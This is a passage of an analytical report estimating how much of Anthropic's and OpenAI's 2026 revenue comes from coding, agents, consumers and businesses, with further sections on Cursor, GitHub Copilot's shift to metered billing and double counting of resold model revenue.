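Below them is a much larger group of more than 11,900 customers, who each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from a little over 950 customers a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them exceeded $1 million and about 250 exceeded $10 million. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes the group as "organisations and prosumers", where prosumers are individuals who subscribe to AI tools for knowledge work. Hardly any individuals can have reached $100,000, since the most expensive Max plan costs $2,400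 a year. The whole group accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each, which is close to the price of a year's Pro subscription.

Existing customers account for much of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. It excludes Pro and Max subscribers from this measure because their fixed price doesn't rise with use. The customers it counts must have put many more of their staff on Claude or started running far more of their work through it, and probably both, since a ninefold increase is hard to explain by hiring or a few extra seats.

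Anthropic estimated that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue over the nine months, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Better enforcement would remove some of that revenue. These customers also have a reason to conceal what they do with the model, so a description of the product they bought is an especially poor guide to what they use it for.

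### The last separate figure for Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public in May. Within about six months of the May launch, it had a revenue run rate of $1 billion. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it put Claude Code's run rate at more than $2.5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports a run rate of $14 billion for the whole company on the same date, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of the total.

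Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly. Anthropic said that Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since the beginning of the year, so it started the year below $1.25 billion. That was under 14% of the company's run rate, which was then about $9 billion. In about six weeks, Anthropic's run rate grew by $5 billion. Claude Code, which had been on general sale for nine months, supplied at least $1.25 billion of that increase, or at least a quarter.

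The $2.5 billion figure for February seems to be the last that Anthropic has published for Claude Code alone, and it was soon out of date. The company's run rate was $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion by the end of May. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written after the confidential filing in June, still gives the $2.5 billion alongside the $47 billion. Because the first figure is from February and the second from May, the 5% share they imply would be right only if Claude Code had stopped growing just after doubling in six weeks.

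Investors noticed the lack of a breakdown. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, listed five gaps between what the public knew in June and what a buyer would need to know to justify Anthropic's valuation. It treated Anthropic's profit margin as dependent on the company's mix of revenue.

### Coding done without Claude Code

The 18% share covers only Claude Code, and a good deal of coding with Claude happens elsewhere. Some of it runs through other companies' tools, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A bank or a games studio can also connect Claude to its own development system, and many people still paste broken functions into the chat window for help. Anthropic earns money from all of these customers, but none of it counts as Claude Code revenue.

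To a smaller extent, the $2.5 billion also overstates coding revenue, because customers use Claude Code for documentation, data analysis and preparing files as well as programming. Many people get Claude Code as part of a package, and Anthropic has not explained how much of a Max subscription it attributes to Claude Code when the subscriber uses both the agent and the chat.

Anthropic's usage studies give some idea of how people use Claude outside Claude Code. For its fifth Economic Index report, Anthropic automatically classified one million conversations from February 2026, drawn from Claude.ai and its API. The Decoder reports that coding was the most common use of Claude.ai, at 35%. That share was falling because programmers were moving to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share of traffic. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of tasks in the "computer and mathematical"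 category rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai.

Anthropic (2026) describes this as a move from "augmentative" use, in which a person works through a problem with the model, to more automated workflows. The programmers who left Claude.ai still used Claude for code, but they had gone from asking for advice to having it do more of the work, and they had moved to a channel where Anthropic charges by the token. This is the most relevant change in the data for a forecast about agents, and someone who looked only at the chat service would miss it.

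These percentages count conversations and don't directly measure revenue. Coding agents use far more tokens than chat does, so coding's share of API revenue is probably higher than its share of API conversations. Claude.ai has many free users, whose conversations bring in no revenue. The sample also leaves out the marketplaces, through which Anthropic makes nearly half of its sales.

### The twentyfold gap in spending

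The S-1 contains one direct comparison between Claude Enterprise users with and without Claude Code. In the third quarter of 2026, those without it spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻, which works out to at most about $1,500 a month.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether the $75 is an average per user or per customer, meaning a whole organisation. Both 华尔街见闻 and Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, give it per user, and Anthropic's prices make the other reading almost impossible. A company that signs up for the self-service Enterprise plan has to take at least 20 seats at $20 each, so it pays at least $400 a month before any use, and the average across such companies could not be $75.

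The gap is large enough that a few programmers can spend as much as hundreds of other employees. In a firm with 1,000 Enterprise users, half of whom have Claude Code, the 500 without it would spend a total of $37,500 a month at the upper limit of $75 each. The top 5% of the Claude Code users, or 25 people, would spend the same amount at their upper limit of $1,500 each.

Claude Code users' share of the firm's total bill depends on how many people have the tool and what the other 95% of its users spend. Anthropic has published neither figure. The table uses three values for the number of users. In one column the remaining Claude Code users spend no more than their colleagues, and in the other they spend $300 a month.

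| Users with Claude Code | Their share of the bill if the other 95% spend $75 | Their share if the other 95% spend $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 30% | 46% | 67% |
| 50% | 66% | 83% |

At a software company, where half the staff might well write code, Claude Code users would account for two-thirds of spending or more. At a hospital or a law firm, they might account for a fifth. The calculation applies only to Claude Enterprise, and it slightly overstates coding's share because programmers also use Claude for email and other things. But it shows why Anthropic's revenue can depend heavily on programmers even if most people with access to Claude at work never work with code.

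Even Anthropic's heaviest Enterprise users spent at most $1,500 a month on average, which is less than the $2,000 a month for low-end agents in FutureSearch's breakdown and no more than 15% of the $10,000 for software development agents. That $1,500 is per person, and one person may run several agents at the same time, so the price per agent is lower still. Anthropic's Managed Agents service charges $0.08 per hour of active session for hosting, plus tokens, so an agent that ran nonstop would add about $58 a month in hosting charges. By these figures, coding agents look like an expensive tool for engineers, and Anthropic collects only a small part of an engineer's wage for them.

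That doesn't mean the agents do only a small part of an engineer's work. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who kept the same budget could buy about two-thirds more tasks, and Anthropic's revenue from that customer would not change. If the price per task keeps falling, revenue from coding will grow more slowly than the amount of coding.

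### An estimate of coding's share

Estimates of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue range from under 10% to over half, with no stated method. Some of the low ones may come from dividing the old Claude Code revenue figure by a newer company total. The high ones could be right, but readers can't check them without knowing the assumptions behind them.

A better estimate for the third quarter of 2026 can start from the known split, 78% usage-based and 22% subscription. Let *c* be Claude Code's share of revenue, and suppose that two-thirds of Claude Code's revenue is metered and one-third comes from subscriptions. Let *a* be coding's share of the remaining usage-based revenue, and *b* its share of the remaining subscription revenue. Coding's share of the total, *s*, is then

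$$s = c + a\left(0.78 - \tfrac{2}{3}c\right) + b\left(0.22 - \tfrac{1}{3}c\right)$$

Each of the three inputs needs a range. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown from $14 billion in February to $68 billion. If Claude Code's revenue has only grown at the same rate, *c* is still 18%. If Claude Code has supplied a quarter of the added revenue, as it did at the beginning of the year, *c* is about 24%. If it has supplied a third, *c* is about 30%.

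In February, 35% of Claude.ai conversations concerned coding, which is a natural starting point for *b*. The true figure could be lower by now, because programmers have been leaving the chat interface, or higher, because paying users are more likely to be professionals than non-paying users. A range of 20% to 50% allows for both.

There is much less evidence about *a*, which covers other companies' coding tools and firms' own development systems. The estimate uses values of 10%, 25% and 40% for it.

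| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's share of revenue (*c*) | 18% | 24% | 30% |
| Coding in other metered use (*a*) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Coding in other subscriptions (*b*) | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Coding's share of all revenue (*s*) | 28% | 44% | 59% |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that coding brings in about 30 to 60% of Anthropic's revenue, most likely a little under half. The middle estimate is about $7.5 billion for the quarter. This includes all kinds of coding, so the part from agents working largely on their own is smaller by an unknown amount.

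The assumption that two-thirds of Claude Code's revenue is metered does not matter, because the middle estimate would still be 44% if the proportion were one-half. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue could be below 10%, the lowest of the circulating estimates, only if Claude Code's run rate were under $7 billion and nobody else were using Claude for code. That would put Claude Code's run rate at less than three times its February level, while the company's revenue grew almost fivefold.

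Most of the uncertainty comes from *a*. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising *a* from 10% to 40% increases coding's share of all revenue by 19 percentage points, about twice the effect of moving the Claude Code input across its whole range. The value of *a* could depend largely on what Anthropic's five largest customers buy. They supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, and in the middle case all metered revenue outside Claude Code is 62% of revenue. If those five bought metered access only for coding tools, *a* would be at least 34% before counting smaller customers.

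These five customers probably do not buy Claude mainly for their own staff. An average of $1.7 billion in nine months is about $184 million a month, enough to pay for more than 120,000 people who each spend $1,500 a month. Few companies have that many programmers, let alone that many who use Claude Code as heavily as the top 5%. Most of the five probably build Claude into products they sell. Those products may well be coding tools, but a company with a popular assistant for office work could spend as much.

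## OpenAI's revenue from consumers and businesses

Unlike Anthropic, which sells mainly to organisations, OpenAI grew large by selling ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals. Its revenue from businesses caught up with its revenue from consumers only in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, so it has published nothing as detailed as Anthropic's S-1. Most of the figures come from statements by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, to staff, shareholders and journalists. They divide revenue by type of customer, so the share from coding or from agents can only be inferred.

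### Mostly subscriptions until 2026

Individuals supplied about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2025. FutureSearch estimates that 58% came from ordinary personal subscriptions and 8% from agents, which then probably meant the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. By June the run rate had reached $10 billion, up from around $5.5 billion in 2024, according to a news report that Willison quotes. That total covered consumer products, business versions of ChatGPT and the API, but not licensing fees from Microsoft or large one-time deals, so it somewhat understates what OpenAI earned from other companies.

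OpenAI's paying business users grew from two million in February 2025 to three million in June. ZDNET's *As OpenAI hits 1 million business customers* reports that later in the year it had seven million seats, 40% more than two months earlier.

Even so, consumer subscriptions still brought in most of OpenAI's revenue in December, according to *OpenAI boasts enterprise win days after internal 'code red' on Google threat* (Bellan, 2025). The article also cites an index from Ramp, a corporate spending company, in which close to 36% of American businesses were ChatGPT Enterprise customers and 14.3% were Anthropic customers.

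The way OpenAI charged businesses may be part of the explanation. The number of ChatGPT messages in its enterprise data grew eightfold in about a year, but a firm on a fixed fee per seat pays the same however many messages its staff send.

Friar later told shareholders that OpenAI entered 2026 with 60% of its revenue coming from consumers and 40% from businesses. She had expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year.

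### The third quarter of 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue grew 20%, and each now makes up half of the total, according to Friar's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, relayed in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

These statements are enough to work out the second-quarter split, which OpenAI did not publish. If businesses and consumers each brought in $5 billion in the third quarter, then second-quarter revenue was $2.5 billion from businesses and about $4.2 billion from consumers. Those figures add up to the reported total of $6.7 billion. Businesses therefore supplied about 37% of revenue in the second quarter and 50% in the third.

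The match is a real check on Friar's figures, because it can be done without assuming an even split. Let *b* be business revenue and *c* consumer revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars. The two totals and the two growth rates give

$$b + c = 6.7, \qquad 2b + 1.2c = 10$$

and the solution is *b* = 2.45 and *c* = 4.25. Business revenue in the third quarter is then $4.9 billion, or 49% of the total, which is as close to half as anyone could expect from rounded numbers.

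The table compares these results with the earlier estimates, all annualized, and shows how recent the change is. The row for the start of 2026 applies the 60–40 split to a run rate of about $20 billion, because Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* describes the $40 billion reached in August as roughly double the level at the end of 2025. The last row assumes that the even split also holds for September alone.

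| | Consumer | Business | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $4.3B | $2.3B | 35% |
| Start of 2026 | about $12B | about $8B | 40% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $17B | $10B | 37% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $20B | $20B | 50% |
| September 2026 | $25B | $25B | 50% |

For about a year and a half, OpenAI's business revenue grew roughly as fast as its consumer revenue, so the mix hardly changed. Nearly all of the change came in one summer. In June, OpenAI still earned its revenue mainly from chat subscriptions, and three months is a short time from which to infer a trend.

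Consumer revenue also grew. In September, people familiar with the finances told Mills that OpenAI's consumer side had added more revenue during the third quarter than in all of 2025. The table makes this plausible, even with quarterly growth of only 20%. Annualised consumer revenue rose by about $8 billion over 2025, and by about the same amount between the spring and September of 2026. The 20% compares whole quarters, so it misses part of the rise within the summer, and it starts from a far larger base. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) puts total revenue at about 2.6 times the level of a year earlier, which implies $3.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, less than consumers alone now pay OpenAI in a quarter.

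### When business revenue overtook consumer revenue

One of Friar's earlier statements does not fit these numbers well. TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that Friar told shareholders in mid-August that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue. But a business share of 37% in the spring would be down from 40% at the start of the year, even though Friar said enterprise sales had "accelerated much faster than expected".

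Total revenue rose 20% from June to July, and business revenue rose 32%. At those rates, businesses must have supplied at least 45% of June's revenue to reach half of July's. Their share averaged 37% over the quarter that ended in June, so it could have reached 45% that month only if it had risen steeply during the quarter.

A likelier explanation is that "doubled" is a round number. The reconstruction turns out to be very sensitive to it. Keeping consumer growth at 20% and the two totals as reported, small changes in business growth move the shares a long way:

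| Growth in business revenue | Business share, second quarter | Business share, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 59% |
| 90% | 42% | 53% |
| 100% | 37% | 49% |
| 110% | 33% | 46% |

Growth of 90% would put the business share slightly above its January level in the spring and slightly above half in the summer. This fits the August statement better, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) also reports that the business share passed 50% during the third quarter. It fits an even split in November slightly less well. Friar may also have been using run rates in August, or counting partner sales differently. The spring figure is probably around 37 to 42%.

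Another reason for the even split is that OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. If it counted those sales in full, as Anthropic does, businesses would supply up to 64% of the September run rate.

### What the average subscriber pays

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million of them, or over 8%, pay for it. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI had around 500 million weekly users. The critic of *AI 2027* estimated that 20 million of them subscribed, or 4%, while FutureSearch estimated 27 million, or a little over 5%. Since then the number of users has grown 2.4 times and the number of subscribers at least 3.7 times, so OpenAI has been adding consumer revenue partly by persuading existing users to start paying.

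Dividing $5 billion of consumer revenue by three months and 100 million subscribers gives about $17 a month each. That is a bit less than the $20 Anthropic charges for Claude Pro. The figure is rough for several reasons:

- The number of subscribers is a minimum, and the true average falls as the number rises.
- It is also a recent count. If many people joined during the summer, fewer were paying on average over the quarter, and each paid more than $17.
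- Consumer revenue probably includes advertising. At a run rate of $1 billion, that would account for at most 80 cents of the $17.
- Some reports refer to subscribers and others to paying users, which might include people whose employers pay for a seat. If 10 million of the 100 million were employees with seats, the average for the rest would be between $18 and $19.

None of these corrections is likely to change the average by more than a few dollars. ChatGPT's consumer business is a mass-market subscription, and its typical customer pays far less than a wage.

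Even with this average, a small group of heavy users could supply much of the consumer revenue. If 3.5 million people paid $200 a month and everyone else paid $10, the average would still be about $17, but that 3.5% of subscribers would supply 42% of consumer revenue. Some of them would be programmers or consultants who run agents all day on a personal plan. OpenAI has not said how many people have the expensive plans, so a good deal of its consumer revenue could come from agents.

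The business half of OpenAI's revenue includes seats for employees who use ChatGPT only to polish emails, so a shift from consumer to business revenue doesn't measure how much of the work agents do.

### What businesses bought

Friar attributed the growth in business revenue to coding and cybersecurity products, and to companies beginning to adopt Dots, OpenAI's agents for business. Sacra describes Dots as persistent agents that use a cloud computer to work across a customer's connected applications, so a task can continue after the chat ends. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that in July Friar and board chair Bret Taylor had given staff a slightly different list: the GPT-5.6 models, an enterprise agent called ChatGPT Work, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

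Most of these products are agents, and coding is the only kind of work that appears on both lists. This gives some support to the idea that agents are changing OpenAI's revenue mix, but a revenue breakdown would be stronger evidence. Executives who are raising money have an incentive to credit their newest products, and neither list ranks the products or gives an amount for any of them. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with the matter who gave a simpler explanation, that demand had picked up for OpenAI's more recent models and its enterprise products. Customers buy more tokens from a better model for every purpose, including those unrelated to agents.

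OpenAI also cut its prices. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), calls the cuts aggressive and lists them with new models and agents as reasons for the recovery. The cuts were part of a wider fall in AI prices. Benzinga cites a Silicon Data token price index in which prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter after mid-July, under pressure from cheaper Chinese rivals. Only a few months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models at higher API prices.

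Because token prices fell, revenue growth understates how much customers' usage grew. If business customers had bought only tokens and paid a quarter less for each, doubling the revenue would have taken about 2.7 times as many tokens (2 ÷ 0.75). The true multiple was probably lower, since the price cuts came partway through the period and many businesses pay for seats. But Friar told shareholders that the newest model was 54% more efficient at agentic coding, so customers were also getting more work from what they bought.

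At the same time, customers had become more careful about costs. Friar said they had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up large AI bills without showing results, to "cost per unit of intelligence". This is good evidence that their spending on AI is likely to last. A company that doubled its spending after comparing costs with results has presumably found something useful, whereas one that spends freely because its managers want to be seen using AI may stop next year. But customers who compare costs will also move their work to whichever supplier is cheapest.

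Some of OpenAI's new business revenue may have come from customers switching from Anthropic in this way, but switching can't account for all of it. Anthropic's revenue also rose that quarter, by $5.4 billion, about twice what OpenAI's business side added. The revised deal with Microsoft doesn't seem to explain the increase either. Losing the 20% cut of Microsoft's sales would reduce OpenAI's business revenue, and Friar expects the main benefit of being free to sell through other cloud companies to come in 2027.

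Much of the growth seems to have come from small customers. According to 杨, products for small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had more than two million business customers in August, twice as many as a year before. Annualised business revenue of $20 billion works out to about $10,000 per customer.

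That average surely includes some very large accounts, but it covers an entire company's yearly spending and is less than half of the $24,000 a year that FutureSearch used as the price of a single low-end agent. Most of OpenAI's customers evidently buy something closer to office subscriptions than to a team of agents. Anthropic's revenue is more concentrated, with its 11,900 largest customers spending an average of about $2.2 million each over twelve months.

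### Codex and the share from coding

OpenAI's statements about its 2026 results don't give separate revenue for Codex, whereas Anthropic published a run rate for Claude Code in February. The only figure for Codex is an old, relative measure of use. ZDNET reports that use grew tenfold between August 2025 and late that year but doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could still be small in absolute terms.

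A revenue figure for Codex would be as hard to interpret as the one for Claude Code, because any split of a ChatGPT seat's fee between Codex and chat would be arbitrary. ZDNET reports that OpenAI credited Codex and features that search a company's own data for the demand for these seats.

The middle estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was 44%. To match that share, OpenAI would have to earn $4.4 billion a quarter from coding, equal to 88% of all its business revenue. Even if a tenth of consumer revenue came from people who subscribe in order to write code, $3.9 billion would still have to come from business customers, or 78% of business revenue. The remaining business revenue would have to cover seven million or more office seats, the cybersecurity products, Dots, and all use of the API by companies for anything except software.

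Coding therefore very probably makes up a smaller share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI also earns less from coding in dollars, since the middle estimate of Anthropic's coding revenue, $7.5 billion in the third quarter, is more than OpenAI earned from all of its business customers. Anthropic's figure is a little higher because it reports revenue gross, and OpenAI's is lower because it reports revenue net, but these effects are hardly large enough to close the gap.

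Business revenue rose by about $2.5 billion between the two quarters, which sets an upper limit on how much coding contributed to the summer's growth. If all of that increase had come from coding agents, it would have made up a quarter of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, on top of what coding already brought in. The actual contribution must have been smaller, because ChatGPT Work and the other products also added to the increase.

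### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, their revenue run rate was $1 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ads biz reached $1B revenue run rate* (2026). The forecast behind *AI 2027* did not list advertising as a source of revenue, although more than 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

Omitting advertising has had little effect on the forecast's accuracy so far. The billion dollars a year from advertisements is 2% of OpenAI's September run rate. It comes to about 90 cents a year for each of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying, while the average subscriber pays about $200. If one free user in 200 subscribed, OpenAI would gain more than it now earns from showing advertisements to all of them.

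Advertising revenue could grow a great deal from there. Reaching $1 billion within seven months is quick, and 90 cents per free user is a low starting point. If OpenAI earned $10 a year from each free user, advertising would bring in $11 billion a year, more than its business customers were paying on an annual basis in the spring. Advertising revenue depends on how many people use the product and for how long, so it would make OpenAI richer and pay for more computers even if its agents became no more capable.

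### OpenAI's own forecasts

In 2025, OpenAI also forecast its revenue by product, with separate lines for ChatGPT, the API, agents and income from free users. It expected total revenue of about $125 billion in 2029. The company now discusses its results under two categories, consumers and businesses, and the old product lines are spread across them.

| Line in the 2025 forecasts | Where the money comes in now | What OpenAI has disclosed for 2026 |
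|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Consumer subscriptions and business seats | About $5 billion from consumers in the third quarter; nothing separate for seats |
| API | Business | Nothing separate |
| Agents | Consumer subscriptions, seats and the API | Nothing separate |
| Income from free users | Advertising | Run rate of $1 billion in August |

Only the first and last rows have a number beside them, and neither row is about agents, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether agents have earned more or less than the company expected.

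The figure is missing partly because OpenAI has put much of its agent technology into products it already sold. In early 2025 it was considering selling agents separately, at $2,000 to $20,000 a month, which would have produced a separate line of revenue. Instead, Codex comes with ChatGPT seats. Dots began as a tool for businesses, but in November OpenAI started a small trial in which American ChatGPT Pro subscribers can let Dots pay for things with their own cards. Friar's remarks support the forecast that customers would buy more agents, but the forecast that they would buy them separately, at something like a salary, was wrong.

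OpenAI expected its business revenue to equal its consumer revenue by the end of 2026, and that happened between one and two quarters early. This is the only part of its forecast where the categories match. Because Friar was in a good position to know the sales pipeline, the early date suggests that business demand sped up in the summer, and that OpenAI was not simply carrying out a plan to sell more seats.

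Chat and agents will probably become harder to tell apart. Sacra reports that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes so that users no longer have to switch between them. A subscriber might then ask questions and delegate longer tasks for the same monthly fee.

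## Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the resale of models for coding

Programmers can also get coding agents from resellers, companies that build their products on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or another supplier. The best-known resellers are Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub and Cursor, which Michael Truell and three classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2022. GitHub released Copilot in 2021 as a code autocomplete tool. Cursor started with a code editor that did much the same thing, and both companies now sell agents as well.

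### One dollar in three sets of accounts

Suppose a developer pays $1 to have an agent fix a bug, and the toolmaker spends 75 cents of it on Claude through a cloud marketplace. Reuters estimated that Amazon and Google keep 16 cents of each dollar from such sales, so the cloud provider would keep 12 cents and pass 63 cents to Anthropic. Anthropic then pays the same provider 40 cents for the computers that ran the model. Apart from the 16-cent rate, these numbers are illustrative.

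| | Revenue reported | Paid to others in the chain | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Anthropic | $0.75 | $0.52 | $0.23 |
| Cloud provider | $0.52 | $0 | $0.52 |
| Total | $2.27 | $1.27 | $1.00 |

All three companies have followed the accounting rules, yet together they report $2.27 of revenue from $1 of spending. Net reporting would lower the total only to $2.15, because Anthropic would report 63 cents instead of 75.

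One way to correct for this is to count only what final users pay. The other is to subtract from each company's revenue (*R*) whatever it pays to others in the chain (*P*) and add up the remainders, as statisticians do when they measure a country's output:

$$\text{final spending} = \sum_i (R_i - P_i)$$

Both methods give $1, which is the right figure for judging how much developers want coding agents. To judge whether Anthropic can afford its next data centre, the relevant figure is Anthropic's own revenue. The sum of Cursor's and Anthropic's revenue is not the right figure for either purpose.

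SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares, completing the purchase on 14 August 2026. It also leases computing capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX therefore receives the same money twice if a developer pays Cursor, Cursor uses the payment to buy Claude, and Anthropic spends it on renting that capacity.

SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Little of that can have come from programmers. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimates Cursor's revenue at about $4 billion a year, and SpaceX owned the company for only the last 48 days of the quarter, so Cursor would have contributed about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the division's revenue. SpaceX's computing contracts with Anthropic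 and Google are much larger. Sacra puts them at roughly $26 billion a year, though SpaceX has not yet earned this money, which the two companies have committed to spend.

Counting Cursor's revenue twice makes little difference to the industry's total. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $100 billion in July, so adding Cursor's $4 billion would inflate the sum by at most 4%. Double counting distorts estimates of the market for coding agents much more, because resale is a bigger part of that market.

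### Cursor's growth

Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Copilot's run rate at $400 million in November 2024 and Cursor's at $65 million. Cursor reached $200 million by April 2025 and passed $1 billion by the end of that year, the latter according to 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account that draws on another outlet's interviews with employees. In February 2026 Cursor was about $0.5 billion behind Claude Code's $2.5 billion, so its run rate was roughly $2 billion.

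Estimates of Cursor's run rate in spring 2026 range from $2.7 billion (鲍) to $4 billion by May (Sacra). Timing may explain part of the gap. 鲍 describes the $2.7 billion as about 14 times the level of a year earlier, which implies about $193 million, almost exactly Cursor's run rate in April 2025. If 鲍's figure does date from April 2026, Cursor would still have had to grow by nearly half in about a month to reach Sacra's. That is possible for a company growing this fast, but the range seems safer than either estimate. Some investors expected more than $7 billion by the end of the year.

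In July the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心*, put the number of Cursor's paying users on the order of a million. If there were exactly one million, the average customer would pay between $225 and $333 a month, and if there were two million, half that. Either way, Cursor earns several times as much per customer as OpenAI does from its consumer subscribers, who pay about $17 a month.

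The $400 million figure for Copilot is two years old, so it can't show which of the two companies is larger today. Copilot's prices are better documented, and they changed three times between June and October 2026.

### From a flat fee to a meter

Completing a line of code takes little computing, because the model reads only some of the surrounding program and writes a few words. Even a very busy programmer can accept only a limited number of suggestions in a day, so a seller can charge everyone the same monthly fee and be fairly sure of covering its costs.

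Agents remove that natural limit. For example, a seller with 100 developers who each pay $20 a month takes in $2,000. If 90 of them use $5 worth of tokens each, and the other ten run agents and use $200 worth each, the seller spends $2,450. Raising the fee to $25 could drive away the light users, who get the least for their money. If half of them left, revenue would fall to $1,375 and costs only to $2,225, so the loss would grow from $450 to $850.

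In June 2026, GitHub responded by charging by use, replacing fixed limits on requests with credits worth one cent each (Chen, *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026*, 2026). The Japanese site クラウド Watch interpreted this as the collapse of the flat fee and attributed it to the cost of agents (*GitHub Copilot課金変更の衝撃 エージェントAI時代に崩れる「定額」の前提*, 2026). Chat and agents use up credits, but completions, the original product, are still sold at a fixed price.

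GitHub softened the change for organisations by giving them extra credits in June, July and August. When these ended on 1 September, the credits included in a Business seat fell from $30 to $19 and those in an Enterprise seat from $70 to $39, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). The price of a seat stayed the same. The table shows these allowances alongside the individual plans listed in ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* on 26 August.

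| Plan | Monthly price | Credits included | Discount if the customer uses them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $15 | 33% |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 | 44% |
| Max | $100 | $200 | 50% |
| Business, June to August | $19 | $30 | 37% |
| Business, from September | $19 | $19 | none |
| Enterprise, June to August | $39 | $70 | 44% |
| Enterprise, from September | $39 | $39 | none |

Three of these prices are inferences. On Pro+ and Max the basic allowance equals the price, and the table assumes the same of Pro, Business and Enterprise. (ChangeRadar lists Pro at $39, which looks like a slip, since its basic allowance is $10.)

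If the assumption is right, a Business seat is now little more than a prepaid minimum, since the customer gets the whole fee back in credits and pays extra for any use beyond them. GitHub makes money on the seat only if customers leave credits unused or if it gets the models for less than the credits cost. Microsoft's long partnership with OpenAI may well give GitHub such a discount.

When the extra credits ended, moderate users faced the largest percentage increase in their bills. For a developer on a Business seat who uses $30 worth of credits a month, the bill rises from $19 to $30, or 58%. A colleague who uses $150 worth was already paying for most of that usage, so their bill rises from $139 to $150, or 8%.

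Heavy users were shocked by their bills in June. *GitHub Copilot Billing Shifts to Consumption After Sept 1* (Chen, 2026) reports that they were paying $150 to $250 a month on top of their subscriptions, that teams with both completion tools and agents were spending $200 to $600 per developer, and that one long agent run could use up a month's allowance. These are customers' reports and may well come from those with the worst bills. By comparison, a chat session with an expensive model cost about 21 cents, so $19 would cover about 90 of them.

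On 28 August GitHub announced that it was preparing to reopen Business and Enterprise to new customers, with changes to billing (GitHub, 2026). Pro, Pro+ and Max were still closed to new subscribers. A company doesn't normally turn away profitable customers it can serve, so GitHub was probably short of computing power, losing money on heavy users, or both. By the end of October enterprise customers were paying for every agent feature in credits, according to *GitHub Copilot Gains Autonomous Agent Capabilities* (Cross, 2026).

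Metering moves the risk of an expensive task from the seller to the buyer. This should improve the seller's margins, but it also gives the buyer a reason to watch spending. Chen describes engineering managers sending routine tasks to cheaper models and storing repeated prompts to avoid paying full price to process them again.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue came from Cursor

According to 鲍, an employee who knew the figures said that Cursor's API use once accounted for 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That share is hard to reconcile with the two companies' sales. The table compares Cursor's run rate at several dates with Anthropic's recognised revenue in the same quarter, multiplied by four.

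| | Cursor's run rate | Anthropic's revenue, annualised | Cursor as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $0.1B | $1.5B | 7% |
| April 2025 | $0.2B | $3.1B | 6% |
| End of 2025 | just over $1B | $8.2B | 12% |
| February 2026 | about $2B | $18.9B | 11% |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7B–$4B | $46.2B | 6–9% |

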